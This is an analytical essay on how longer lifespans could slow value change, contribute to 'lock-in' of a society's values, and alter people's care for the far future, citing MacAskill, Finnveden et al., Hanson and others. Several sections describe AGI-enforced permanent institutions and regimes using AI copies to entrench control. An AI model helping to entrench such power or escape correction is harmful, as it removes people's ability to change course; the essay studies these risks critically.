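Ryder wrote that new cohorts make change possible without determining its direction, though supporters of generational replacement tend to assume that the young have better values. *Young Republicans are becoming more conservative* (Sides, 2026) gives a current example. Between 2022 and 2024, support for traditional gender roles rose by 17 points among Republicans aged 18 to 30 and by 5 points among those aged 45 to 64. Over five years, opposition to same-sex marriage rose by about 20 points among Republicans aged 18 to 34 and did not change among those over 65.

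These surveys include few people in each age group, and Sides is unsure whether the trend will last. If it does, people who think same-sex marriage was moral progress should want the older Republicans to live longer.

In 2015 the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth reported that Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still far more antisemitic decades later than those born before or after. Longer lives would have kept more of the older, less indoctrinated Germans in the electorate, but they would also have kept the indoctrinated ones there for an extra lifetime.

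If everyone who turned 18 from some year onwards held a new view, and nobody older ever changed their mind, the view would take decades or centuries to reach a majority of adults. In the evenly aged societies of the earlier turnover table, it would take 31 years in the 80-year society, 71 years in the 160-year society and 491 years in the 1,000-year society. The delay would be the same for a cruel idea as for a humane one, and replacing either in the same way would take just as long.

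Longer lives would affect gradual change differently, delaying it without stopping it. Imagine that each year's new adults support some reform by half a point more than the previous year's, and that people never change their minds after 18. If everyone lived to 80, average support would rise by half a point a year. If rejuvenation then doubled everyone's lifespan while births stayed the same, nobody would die for the next 80 years, and support would rise by only a quarter of a point a year. After that, it would rise by half a point a year again, because the oldest people would hold views from 142 years earlier instead of 62, so each death would shift the average further. Support would remain 20 points lower than it would otherwise have been, a delay of 40 years.

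So Fukuyama's "never" is too strong even if adults' views are fixed, as long as new generations keep arriving and keep differing from their parents. Longer lives might weaken both conditions. Young people would be a smaller minority, and because older people would control most of the schools, media and jobs, the young might agree with their elders more than they do now.

All of the measured rates come from people who expected to live to about 80. A 70-year-old today has little time to benefit from rethinking her politics or religion, and she would have more reason to do it if she had 90 healthy years ahead of her. Kiley and Vaisey found a small hint that age can bring new thinking. On eight of their questions, including whether ageing parents should live with their children and whether suicide is acceptable after bankruptcy, older people made more lasting changes than young ones. Kiley and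 Vaisey suggest that people may not have to think about such things until later in life. People who lived to 160 would face many more questions for the first time, but no survey can yet show whether they would answer them with an open mind.

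## Could longer lives fix a society's values for good?

In the last section's example, doubling everyone's lifespan delayed a gradual reform by 40 years, after which support rose at its old pace. People waiting for the reform would lose a great deal, but the society would still end up in the same place. Some philosophers and AI researchers fear that a society's values could instead stop changing for good, which they call lock-in, and several of them list longer lives as a possible cause.

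### What counts as lock-in

The philosopher Toby Ord wrote in The Precipice (2020) that lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". This description fits rule by an ageless dictator badly, because he could hold free elections next week. His country's future is predictable only because he doesn't want to hold them.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, define lock-in by uncertainty. They reject Ord's definition because it depends on who is able to make a change, which is hard to settle for beings designed to dislike certain changes. Under their definition, a feature of the long-run future locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty about it before, and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. Suppose ten forms of government were equally likely in a country's distant future, and after an ageless general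 seized power, one of them had a 95% chance. The coup would have locked in the country's form of government, even though the general could still resign.

The probabilities in this definition are those an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of civilisations like ours. The observer still cannot predict the weather or the genes of people not yet born. So a future that looks open to us may already be locked in.

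Finnveden and colleagues worry most about "global value lock-in", after which every powerful actor holds values from a much smaller set than before and is very unlikely to adopt others. They have in mind lock-in that lasts at least millions of years. The values need not be bad, and they admit that their definition does not distinguish one person's rash decision from the settled view of a society that has thought carefully for centuries.

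William MacAskill, a philosopher who argues that improving the far future is a key moral priority, calls this the best definition he knows. But in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" because "lock-in" suggests that change is impossible, and he is mainly concerned with cases where people in power could change course but never do. Defining lock-in as a lasting state of society also fails, since a society could be stuck in an endless cycle of boom and bust. If the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but the far future could still be very different as a result.

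MacAskill counts an effect as persistent path-dependence if it could easily have gone another way, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and changes how good we should expect the far future to be. A 40-year delay to a reform is too short to count on its own. It would count only if something permanent happened during those 40 years, such as a government handing the enforcement of its constitution to AI systems before the reform had won a majority. Much of the case for worrying about life extension depends on a delay coinciding with a permanent change like this.

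### Why no regime has lasted

*AGI and Lock-in* lists four reasons why past governments failed to last:

- **Foreign intervention.** Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it.
- **Ageing and death.** A new ruler may see things differently from the old one, and in democracies new generations keep bringing new views.
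- **New technology.** Farming brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread.
- **Rebellion.** A regime's own soldiers may turn on it, or its subjects may overpower it.

Life extension would weaken only one of these, and the benefit to a regime would depend on what happened to the others. Suppose that each of the four has a 0.5% chance every year of ending a regime's control over its country's values:

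| What can still end the regime's control | Yearly hazard | Average time it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2% | 50 years |
| Everything except ageing and death | 1.5% | 67 years |
| Ageing and death only | 0.5% | 200 years |
| Nothing | 0% | No limit |

Ending ageing in today's world would add 17 years in this example. The effect would be much greater if other technology had already made a regime secure against foreign enemies, new technology and rebels, because ageing would then be the last limit on its rule.

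The real causes are also not independent of one another. Bryan Caplan saw succession as the main source of ideological change in communist states. In an excerpt posted by Econlib (2005), he argued that totalitarian states have to let future leaders learn about the outside world to keep up with freer rivals, but that what those leaders see there makes them lose faith in the system. A ruler who never needed a successor could escape this dilemma. Caplan concluded that the great technological danger is "anything that helps solve the problem of succession". According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he also thinks totalitarian rule would become more stable with better surveillance or with no free countries left for comparison.

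Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, treats the death of a powerful person and the replacement of the population as separate sources of social change. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he expects technology to weaken both, along with two other sources, natural disasters and the limits on what a government can monitor. He is less sure that it would weaken competition between societies, because even a government with complete control at home could be attacked from abroad.

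### How a short period of control could become a long one

MacAskill describes several developments that could make a society's values last. AGI systems could run institutions, people could live indefinitely, parents and governments could choose the values of the beings they create, and people could edit their own beliefs. Power might also become concentrated in a few hands, defence might become much easier than attack, and inventors might run out of major technologies to discover.

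MacAskill's example of immortality is Joseph Stalin. If Stalin had been able to copy his mind into a computer in the 1950s, or train an AGI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army. MacAskill says a similar dynamic could apply to people whose bodies never aged, but most of the danger in the example comes from copying. An ageless Stalin would still be one man who needed sleep and relied on generals with ambitions of their own.

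Longer lives would also give rulers a stronger motive to make their regimes last. Today, a ruler has to care about what happens after his death to want his regime to last for centuries. If he could expect to be alive then, MacAskill writes, "mere self-interest would do". Finnveden and colleagues make the same point and add that AGI might make wars and upheavals come much faster. Rulers might then have to make society far more stable just to survive for a normal lifetime. Once they had set up the surveillance and enforcement this required, keeping control for longer might take little extra effort.

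MacAskill thinks a regime could reach what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", a phrase that echoes Aubrey de Grey's longevity escape velocity. Suppose the leaders of a world government are very likely to keep power for 10 years. They use that time to make themselves very likely to keep it for another 20, then use those 20 years to secure 40 more, and so on. They would not need a plan for eternity at the start. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that they also would not need to pay for total stability, invent all the technology for it or decide exactly which values to preserve at that point.

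Whether this ends in lock-in depends on how fast the risk falls. If the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each period, and each period is twice as long as the last, starting at 10 years, they have a 59% chance of lasting five periods (310 years) and a 17% chance of lasting 17 (1.3 million years). The chance keeps falling towards zero, but very slowly. If the risk of failure also halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance never drops below about 81%. Nobody knows whether either pattern is realistic, since no regime has lasted more than a few such periods.

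A mortal leader couldn't carry out the plan alone. If he began at 60, he would probably die in his seventies or eighties, during the second period. In scenario B he would die in the fourth. In scenario C, where the yearly risk of death is 1 in 1,000, he would on average reach the seventh, but his chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only about 1 in 22,000. Not aging could therefore help a ruler start the plan, but his values could last for millions of years only if successors shared them or machines enforced them.

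### Could values last without long-lived people?

Successors and machines might fix a society's values for good even if everyone still died at 80. MacAskill explains how a dominant power could preserve a constitution. It would train an AGI to understand the constitution and want to enforce it, then give that AGI control over the police and the army. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no accident could destroy them all. Because the working systems' goals might shift as they learned new things, it would reload the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to replacing the Supreme Court with the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton.

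A stored mind could preserve values much better than writing can. Finnveden and colleagues note that we cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technology, but a stored mind could answer such questions. Computers can protect it from decay by keeping many copies and correcting any that differ. The researchers are confident that AGI would allow people to store values without loss. They are less sure that AI systems could keep acting on those values as they learned, but think it more likely than not.

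A regime could also design its citizens. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and thinks that people might eventually choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were certain to support him would not need secret police. Even without a dictator, parents might all give their children the moral views of the day, ending the disagreement between generations that now drives change.

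Some values have lasted a long time without life extension. The framers of the US Constitution died long ago, yet some of their liberal values have persisted and gained power for over 250 years. *What We Owe the Future* (MacAskill, 2022) describes a pattern of "early plasticity, later rigidity". According to the summary in *On the prospects of longtermism* (Persson and Savulescu, 2024), early Christians might have taken various attitudes to circumcision or infanticide, but once their attitude settled, it stayed fixed for well over a thousand years. The American values passed through about ten generations and the Christian ones through dozens, so death protects less against lasting ideas than people who worry about life extension assume.

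People who stayed alive might also change their values. MacAskill writes that the same beings "with the same foundational values" could hold power indefinitely, but staying in power doesn't guarantee that their values would stay the same. The economist Robin Hanson made this objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the 2022 book, noting that firms, clubs, cities and nations can last far longer than people and that their values often change greatly. If 1% of adults changed their minds for good on a question every two years, as the last section assumed, more than 99% would do so at least once in 1,000 years.

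That calculation extrapolates a result from a few years to ten centuries, and an ageless ruler surrounded by flatterers might be challenged less often than the people in the surveys. MacAskill's idea of self-modification would remove the doubt. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind, and social pressure might lead ordinary people to do something similar. But this would require a treatment that edits the mind, which is a different invention from one that repairs the body.

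### Before AGI or after it

Life extension would matter in different ways depending on who had it and whether it came before AGI.

If everyone had rejuvenation before AGI arrived, public opinion would reflect older views than it otherwise would when the important decisions came. In the last section's example of a gradual reform, doubling lifespans would leave support 5 points lower after 20 years, so a reform that would have had 52% support would have 47%. If voters then wrote their values into institutions that AGI enforced, the difference might become permanent, even though the treatment had only slowed the change in opinion.

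Longer lives could fix a society's values for good only if the treatment arrived well before AGI. MacAskill cited a 2025 Metaculus forecast that gave a 77% chance of AGI by 2045, on one definition. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he estimated a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would begin within ten years. Drugs that only slow ageing would take decades to add many survivors, so slower turnover would have little time to change the average voter's opinions before AGI arrived.

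Rejuvenation could affect rulers much sooner if a few people had it before AGI. At the death rates for US men used earlier in this report, a 72-year-old has about a 45% chance of living another 15 years. Restoring him once to his condition at 60 would raise that to 75%. A treatment too rare to change national statistics could therefore determine whether an autocrat was still in power when his country acquired AGI. MacAskill thinks a single country could use AGI to lock in its institutions at home, even if nobody ruled the world.

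Keeping an old autocrat alive seems to be where biological life extension could matter most for lock-in. That would require a powerful treatment very soon, though, and the most advanced reprogramming trial has so far treated only the eye. Keeping him alive would also change little if his party would have installed the same kind of regime under his successor.

If life extension came after AGI, perhaps as a result of the technological boom AGI caused, a government that wanted to preserve its values could already do so with AGI-run institutions. Longer lives would mostly add a self-interested motive. They might matter more if nobody was trying to lock in values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that values could settle by default if people stopped dying, inventors had found all the major technologies, anyone could easily give AGI any goal, and no goal gave its holder an advantage over rivals.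 In that world, life extension would end one of the last ordinary sources of change, but new generations could still bring change if people kept having children and didn't design their views.

### Would anyone be powerful enough?

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* requires an AGI-run institution with no serious rival. In *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib object that no institution in history has had such "uncontested military and economic dominance". They consider lock-in mainly a question of how such an institution could arise, and they see no obvious route to one if AGI emerges in liberal democracies, because elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming dominant. Groups that disagreed could strike a permanent bargain enforced by AI, but it is unclear why they would prefer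 that to a contract or law they could later revise.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lasting institutions are feasible, so history is not a decisive objection to them. They argue that a world government has been technically possible for too short a time for its absence to be strong evidence. MacAskill, by contrast, makes a claim about likelihood. He thinks AI could improve so fast that a small lead would soon become decisive. Karnofsky similarly suggests that a lead of a few months could amount to several centuries of scientific progress. Goldstein and Salib's reply is strongest for democracies with several competing AI companies and weakest for countries that are already autocracies.

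Goldstein and Salib also argue that democracy becomes more valuable as longer lives make lock-in easier. Voters can remove whoever is in charge when they notice that things are going badly, even if they don't know the best policy. Without regular transfers of power, a long-lived dictator could keep a bad policy in place for much longer than one with a normal lifespan.

However, longer lives could weaken the same mechanism from within. Losing parties accept elections because they expect to win later, and some of that hope rests on new voters. If 60% of an ageless electorate held a view and rarely changed their minds, the other 40% might wait for centuries. The minority would still have elections and free speech, but less reason to accept defeat. Democracies with very long-lived voters would need to rely more on persuasion than today's do, because new voters would replace old ones more slowly.

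Hanson doubts lock-in for another reason. He distinguishes a power that seizes the world and imposes its values from competition that gradually favours values that help their holders win. He thinks immortality would produce neither. Bacteria, until recently thought to be immortal, compete fiercely, and ageless people or AI systems could do the same. He thinks only an AI that suddenly outgrew everyone else combined could take over in the way MacAskill fears, which he considers unlikely. A reader of MacAskill's summary similarly asked whether immortals with conflicting values would fight until natural selection left only some of them.

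Competition could also lead to lock-in. Karnofsky notes that if hard-working, aggressive beings always won, they would eventually fill the galaxy, and the result would be predictable. That is lock-in on Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition, even without a dictator. Karnofsky distinguishes this future from one in which governments fix whatever they like and from one that stays unpredictable, perhaps because people take steps to keep it so. He also admits that his argument about lock-in is among the least developed parts of his work.

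Attempts to prevent lock-in could cause it. MacAskill's book proposed a "long reflection", a safe period, perhaps of many centuries, in which people would debate what a good future looks like before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to limit competition for that long could keep control permanently. Persson and Savulescu discuss a similar problem, which MacAskill calls the "lock-in paradox". A society has to protect some institutions permanently, such as tolerance, to stop worse ones from taking over, but tolerance also gives intolerant movements a chance to grow. Creating a strong world authority to guard against ageless rulers would also risk causing lock-in.

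Goldstein and Salib doubt that value lock-in matters much when choosing institutions, because markets can serve people well even if their morals never improve. They concede that this argument depends on judging welfare by whether people get what they prefer. If some things are good for people whatever they prefer, a society with fixed values could efficiently supply the wrong things forever.

### Is slower change worse change?

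In *Effects of anti-aging research on the long-term future* (2020), Matthew Barnett complained that people who cared about the far future had paid little attention to longer lives. He posted it on a forum for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good. He thought longer lives would probably bring faster economic growth and intellectual progress, the end of today's health and retirement systems (at least 22% of US output, by his estimate), more inequality unless governments acted, and faster environmental damage along with faster solutions. He also expected values to drift more slowly. He imagined the heads of the 50 largest technology companies staying in charge for decades, while being more capable than the younger people below them.

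Barnett described his thesis as neutral because he claimed that the effects would be large, not that they would be good. Most of the replies concerned values. Michael St Jules argued that much moral progress happens because people with wrong views die, and that slowing that progress might leave society with worse values when advanced AI locked them in. He was thinking of animals, and expected people who grew up eating plant-based or laboratory-grown food to care more about them, and perhaps later about AI systems that could suffer.

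Stefan Schubert cited an analysis in which younger generations replacing older ones explained more of the shift in opinion than people changing their minds did on all but two of eight survey questions, those on same-sex marriage and marijuana. On average, the effect of replacement was about twice as large. He added that the first treatments would lengthen lives only slightly, so in the early years the harm from slower replacement might outweigh any benefit from people caring more about a future they would live to see.

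Barnett answered that we should not assume the young are right. He regards morals as more like preferences than like science, so each generation sees its own values as an improvement on the last generation's and the next generation's as somewhat worse. Early twentieth-century communists and prohibitionists probably expected everyone to agree with them by now. He thinks people trust future generations too much because the young have always gained power as their elders died, and because past values seem to have been moving towards ours. His argument is good against the claim that turnover reliably improves values. It is weaker against the claim that turnover keeps a society able to change, because such a society can correct its mistakes.

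Will Bradshaw, who had worked in ageing research, was cautiously optimistic. He thought some of the conservatism of experienced people, such as respect for institutions that work, would be useful over the long run. Slower technological progress might even be welcome if it gave people more time to deal with new dangers, since most inventions would still arrive eventually. He was less sure about culture, because a society may never recover what it loses, and he worried most about countries with bad institutions. He suggested judging the whole subject by how likely humans are to still be making important decisions in 50 to 150 years. If AI is making them by then, slower turnover among humans will matter much less.

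Emanuele Ascani objected that research can only make a cure for ageing arrive sooner, because someone will find one eventually. The side effects would happen anyway, so he thought they were negligible compared with the 36.5 million lives he estimated would be saved for each year sooner the cure arrived. Barnett replied that timing could matter enormously if there was a critical period in which a society's values became locked in. Whether people were already living much longer when that period began might then affect the society for a billion years. If there was no such period, he agreed with Ascani.

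### If people had stopped ageing centuries ago

Sandberg's average did not settle Owen Cotton-Barratt's fear of a few extremely secure dictators. To test our intuitions, Cotton-Barratt imagined a button that would have stopped people from ageing or dying of disease 3,000, 1,000, 300 or 100 years ago. He would not want to press it for any of those dates. Food was scarce for most of history, so more people might have died of hunger and violence instead. He also thought it much more likely that some dictator would have conquered the world and kept it, and that established people would have suppressed new ideas that threatened them.

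Persson and Savulescu repeat MacAskill's example that if the dominant values of the eighteenth century had been locked in, we would still have slavery. Many people who would happily cure ageing today would hesitate to say it should have been cured in 1700, and they need a reason to think our own moral blind spots are less serious than those of that time.

The test is biased, however, because we judge the past by the values that won. Someone living in 1700 would probably have been horrified by our values and might have pressed the button to prevent them. The test also changes more than lifespan, since an ageless population in 1700 would have had few of the contraceptives, elections and international contacts that exist now. Matt Brooks, a commenter, argued that people can now organise against a tyrant worldwide and tolerate tyranny less than they used to. Cotton-Barratt agreed that starting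 now would probably be fine and much safer than starting 1,000 years ago, but asked whether waiting another 200 years would be safer still.

Brooks replied that such a wait would condemn billions of people to early deaths. Ben Millwood, another commenter, objected that permanent totalitarian rule could also lead to billions of deaths. Brooks agreed, but said that the size of the risk mattered. Using made-up figures, he said he thought waiting 200 years would be a mistake if it cut the risk of permanent totalitarian rule only from 0.4% to 0.39%.

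By Ascani's estimate of 36.5 million deaths a year, a 200-year delay would mean 7.3 billion early deaths. If the delay lowered the risk of permanent tyranny by Brooks's figure of one chance in 10,000, it would be worthwhile only if that tyranny were at least as bad as 73 trillion early deaths. A steady population of 8 billion people who live to 80 has 100 million births a year, so the tyranny would have to ruin the life of everyone born for 730,000 years. Someone who doubts that any regime could last so long should side with Brooks. Someone who thinks lock-in could last millions of years, and who cares as much about distant people as about those alive today, could reasonably side with Cotton-Barratt, if the risk did fall by that much.

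There is no evidence that delaying life extension would stop a society's values from becoming fixed. Delay might allow better institutions to develop, or it might give a dictatorship time to spread. It would also mostly harm the wrong people. *Increased Longevity and Immortal Dictators*, a reply from the longevity advocates at Lifespan.io, points out that the ordinary people who would die, including tyrants' own victims, vastly outnumber the tyrants.

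One commenter suggested replacing the single button with one that gives everybody an extra year of healthy life. Researchers would probably produce such buttons from time to time, and society could watch the effects of one before pressing the next. This describes scenario A better and leaves room to correct mistakes, but it wouldn't help if a powerful treatment arrived suddenly. Cotton-Barratt, who said he was enormously uncertain, thought an ideal society would probably have ended ageing, but he tentatively doubted that ending it would improve ours. He would rather wait until society was mature enough.

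If AGI arrives by 2045, most of a 200-year delay in life extension would come after the moment when values were most likely to lock in. Waiting only until then would lead to far fewer deaths, roughly 700 million over 20 years on Ascani's figures. But it would protect society only if rulers waited too, since their longer lives would be the most dangerous.

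## Would people who expect to live for centuries take better care of the future?

An ageless ruler would have a selfish reason to make his regime last, because he would still be there to enjoy it. Some supporters of life extension think the same motive would make ordinary people more careful about the future. Someone who expects to be alive in 300 years has a personal stake in the climate, the national debt and the chance of war at that time, whether or not she cares about anyone else. Merion West's *Why "Longtermism" Needs Anti-Aging Science to Succeed* says the people of the distant future "may include some of us".

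Goldstein and Salib argue that market prices reflect what living people want, and living people usually care little about those who will be alive centuries from now, so investors spend too little on distant benefits and on avoiding distant harm. They write that even an entirely selfish being that expected to live for millennia would need "to ensure that the future is a good place to live".

### What a benefit in 200 years is worth today

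The strength of this motive depends on how much people value things they have to wait for. Economists often assume, as in *Equilibrium policies when preferences are time inconsistent* (2008), that a person faces the same hazard of death, π, every year, so the chance of still being alive after t years is e^(−πt). This "perpetual youth" assumption fits people today badly but describes scenario C exactly.

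People may also be impatient, preferring good things sooner even when they are certain to live. If δ is the yearly rate of this pure impatience, a selfish person values a future benefit at

value today = benefit × e^(−(π + δ)t)

On average, someone with a 2% annual risk of death will live another 50 years, and someone with a 0.1% risk will live another 1,000. The table shows how much each would value a $1,000 benefit today.

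| | In 20 years, no impatience | In 20 years, 1% impatience | In 200 years, no impatience | In 200 years, 1% impatience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard of 2% | $670 | $549 | $18 | $2.50 |
| Hazard of 0.1% | $980 | $803 | $819 | $111 |

The longer-lived person values the benefit in 200 years about 45 times as highly as the shorter-lived person does, whether or not we also account for impatience. The real gap would be wider, because a constant 2% hazard leaves one person in 55 alive after 200 years, and nobody today has that good a chance of living so long. For a benefit 20 years away, the longer-lived person values it less than 1.5 times as highly. Life extension would therefore raise the value people place on solving slow problems such as rising seas far more than the value they place on ordinary public spending.

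Even slight impatience removes most of the value, though. Someone who expects to live for another millennium but discounts the future by 1% a year would still pay no more than $111 for the $1,000 benefit. Cutting her annual risk of death to 0.01% would raise that only to $133. Once ageing had ended, people would neglect the far future mainly because they were impatient, not because they expected to die.

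### Gains people keep and gains they share

Longer lives would encourage some kinds of investment more than others. Goldstein and Salib distinguish private goods, whose returns the investor keeps, from "quasi-public" goods such as new technology, which everyone can use without using it up. A long-lived person who saves for her own distant future does nothing for people not yet born, but they benefit if she pays for research. Goldstein and Salib point out that, in one influential theory, such discoveries drive most economic growth, and that long-lived people would be around to enjoy faster growth. But they concede that selfish people would prefer private goods, other things being equal.

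Each contributor to a shared good receives only a tiny part of the benefit their own money buys. Suppose a research programme costs each of a country's ten million citizens $1,000 and then raises everyone's income by $20 a year. An income of $20 a year for life is worth 20/(π + δ) today. With 1% impatience, that is $667 to the person with a 2% hazard and $1,818 to the person with a 0.1% hazard. If both are selfish, the shorter-lived one votes against the programme and the longer-lived one votes for it. But neither would donate to it, because someone who gave $1,000 alone would fund a ten-millionth of the programme and gain two millionths of a dollar a year.

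Longer lives would help the shared future mainly through taxes and laws. Goldstein and Salib expect democracies to be good at providing shared goods, because the cheapest way for a leader to win over half the electorate is to fund things everyone enjoys. A dictator who depends on a few generals can pay them instead. Ageless citizens might want their government to invest for the next three centuries, but a dictator might largely ignore their wishes.

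Longer lives would also make privileges more valuable. A law that kept competitors out of someone's business and earned him $20,000 a year would be worth $667,000 to him if his annual risk of death were 2%, and $1.8 million if it were 0.1%. At the lower risk, he could justify spending almost three times as much on lobbying to keep the law. He would also keep the whole return, unlike someone who gave money to research. Selfish people with long horizons would often profit more from entrenching their own position than from improving the world.

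### Do people invest more when they expect to live longer?

In *Life Expectancy and Human Capital Investments*, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney studied how girls' schooling in Sri Lanka changed when childbirth became much safer. Between 1946 and 1953, deaths in childbirth fell by about 70%, from 1.8 to 0.5 per 100 live births, as the government opened clinics, provided free ambulances and adopted drugs such as penicillin. Women had five children on average, so at the earlier rate their lifetime risk of dying in childbirth was roughly 9%. After the fall, a girl could expect more years in which to use what she learned at school.

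The two economists compared girls with boys, the years before the change with the years after it, and districts where deaths fell a lot with districts where they fell less. Better schools or hospitals in a district would normally help boys too, so they could not easily explain gains that only girls made. Childbirth also kills adults and does not make schoolchildren ill, so fewer deaths from it would not raise attendance by making pupils healthier, as a drop in malaria might.

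The number of years a 15-year-old girl could expect to live before age 65 rose by 1.5, or 4.1%. Girls' literacy rose by about one percentage point, or 2.5%, which accounts for a third of their progress in catching up with boys. Their schooling increased by 0.17 years, or 4%. Women who had already finished their education showed no detectable change, as one would expect if the gains came from expecting a longer life. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 19 districts, and the main literacy result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

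Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney also calculate that safer childbirth was equivalent to lowering a constant yearly risk of death from 1.10% to 0.93%. According to the discounting formula, that should affect people's choices as much as a fall of 0.17 percentage points in their impatience.

*Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) examined shorter lives instead, using Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited disorder of the nervous system. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Among people who started with this same risk, those with the mutation completed less education and job training than those without it. The elasticity of college attendance with respect to life expectancy was about 1.0, meaning that a 10% shorter life went with roughly 10% less college attendance. In Sri Lanka the elasticity for education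 was between 0.6 and 1.0.

The two results agree well, even though one group gained years of life and the other lost them. Early symptoms may have made studying harder for some people with Huntington's, but this would not affect the Sri Lankan result. Both studies support the idea that people invest more in private goods when they expect to enjoy them for longer. They are weaker evidence about lives of several centuries, since people who expected to live ten times as long would not study for ten times as long. Parents also made many of the decisions in Sri Lanka, so some of them were planning for their daughters' futures rather than their own.

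### Would voters look further ahead?

If people voted according to how many years they had left, we would expect older voters to oppose policies whose benefits would come after their deaths. In *Time Preference and Tax Burden Acceptance*, Yamamura and Ohtake (2026) asked about 12,000 people in Japan to imagine that the tax on purchases would reach 40% in 30 years, but that every percentage point added now would take a point off the future rate. The average respondent was 48 and would be nearly 80 by then. On average, people would accept a rate of 7.5% now, and 31% chose the lowest option, 1%.

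Age by itself made no detectable difference to the survey answers. Impatient respondents accepted less tax, and this link was stronger among older respondents and weaker among those with more children. That fits the idea that older people care less about benefits they may not live to see. But these patterns are only correlations, and Yamamura and Ohtake call them tentative.

Their measure of impatience raises a harder problem for the farsightedness argument. They asked how much people would want in a month's time to give up 10,000 yen today, and the average answer was 11,676 yen, a premium of about 17%. At the US death rates used earlier, a 48-year-old man has about a 0.03% chance of dying in a given month, so hardly any of the premium can come from fear of death. Some of it may come from distrust of the promise or confusion about the question, but ending ageing would not remove those either.

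Impatient respondents were also less willing to pay a tax that would go straight to people much poorer than themselves. This link was stronger than the one between impatience and the 30-year tax plan, even though no waiting was involved. Their apparent short-sightedness may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to put themselves first, which living longer might do little to change.

American climate voters do not fit the simple prediction either. The Environmental Voter Project, a campaign group, estimates in *Gray is the New Green* (2025) that people over 65 make up 34.3% of the voters likely to rank climate or the environment as their top issue. People aged 18 to 34 make up only 18.8%, although they will live with the effects of climate change for much longer. These shares depend partly on how many voters there are of each age, so it is better to compare young people at different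 times. The group estimated that 29.7% of young voters were likely to put climate or the environment first in 2023, when it looked at 18 states, but only 7.7% in 2025. Even if the two samples differ, a fall that large in two years can't have come from a change in how long young people expected to live.

Having children may do more than a longer life expectancy to make people care about the future. *Valuing the Future* (2024) follows people's attitudes before and after they become parents, based on the argument that parenthood makes them think further ahead and can increase their support for climate policy. The weaker effect of impatience among Japanese parents is consistent with this. If long-lived people put off having children for a century, they might care about the future for their own sake but lack a parent's reason to care about it.

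### Could they simply put it off?

People who hope for life extension may already have a personal stake in the distant future. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that this could be true even if the treatment will probably fail. "Prudential" means concerning one's own good. They ask when most of a person's expected benefit from present actions would come more than 100 years from now.

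Take a 30-year-old American who can expect 50 more years. If a treatment kept her yearly risk of death at 0.13%, she would live another 770 years on average, about 94 of them within the next century and 675 after it. Let q be the chance that such a treatment works for her. Most of her expected years lie beyond the next century if

675q > 94q + 50(1 − q),

which is true whenever q is greater than about 8%.

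The calculation assumes that she should care as much about herself in 500 years as about herself next year. Many philosophers think that people have reason to care about their future selves because of psychological connections such as memory, and these fade. If each year preserves 99% of her connection to the year before, the year t years from now counts for only 0.99^t as much as this one. Even if she lived forever, her whole future would be worth only 99 years at full value, and 63 of those would fall in the next century. Her choices would resemble those of someone with 1% impatience, but she would not be making a mistake, because she would have less and less in common with her later selves. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that fading connections could defeat their conclusion for anti-ageing treatment alone.

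Another objection is that even a woman who was certain to live for 1,000 years could put off nearly all her preparations for the far future until she knew more about what she needed. Someone less certain has a further reason to wait, because if she prepared now and the treatment never came, she would have wasted part of a short life. This objection is convincing for most personal plans, with exceptions such as avoiding death and saving money. At 2% interest, $1,000 grows to about $52,000 in 200 years, but only to about $7,200 if it is invested a century late.

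Waiting is a worse policy for many of the problems a whole society faces. Carbon dioxide accumulates in the atmosphere, extinct species do not come back, and a country that postpones repaying its debts owes interest on them. A long-lived voter would live to face the results, so she would have good reason to act early on all of these. She might still delay, because one more year would always seem to do little harm.

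The prospect of life extension could make people more reckless before it arrives, even if they become more careful afterwards. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that their view favours taking greater risks of human extinction with AI than ordinary concern for future generations would, since fast AI progress plausibly makes life extension more likely to arrive in time. If rapid AI development gave a selfish person who would otherwise live 50 more years a 10% chance of living 770 more, her expected remaining life would rise from 50 years to 0.1 × 770 + 0.9 × 50 = 122 years. She would accept up to a 59% chance of immediate extinction in return, or about 14% if she discounted future years at 1% a year. Once she had received the treatment, she would have 770 years to lose and much less to gain from such a bet.

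## What would the long-lived owe to the young and the unborn?

Even people who planned centuries ahead might treat the young badly, because they would have no selfish reason to give up a good job to a younger person or to leave room for people not yet born.

Suppose a healthy man of 150 has had a senior job and a house in the city centre for 90 years. A woman of 30 wants both. Philosophers have several theories of fairness between age groups and disagree about whether anyone owes her anything.

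### Does it even out over a lifetime?

On the complete-life view, fairness compares what people get over their whole lives, not at one moment. A student of 20 is usually poorer than a surgeon of 50, but she has no complaint if she will be as well off at 50. The philosopher Juliana Bidadanure explains the reasoning in *Justice Across Ages* (2023), a reply to critics of her book of the same name. A gap between two people can turn out to be fair once we consider their earlier choices and later prospects. If the gap comes from bad luck, society can compensate the worse-off person later.

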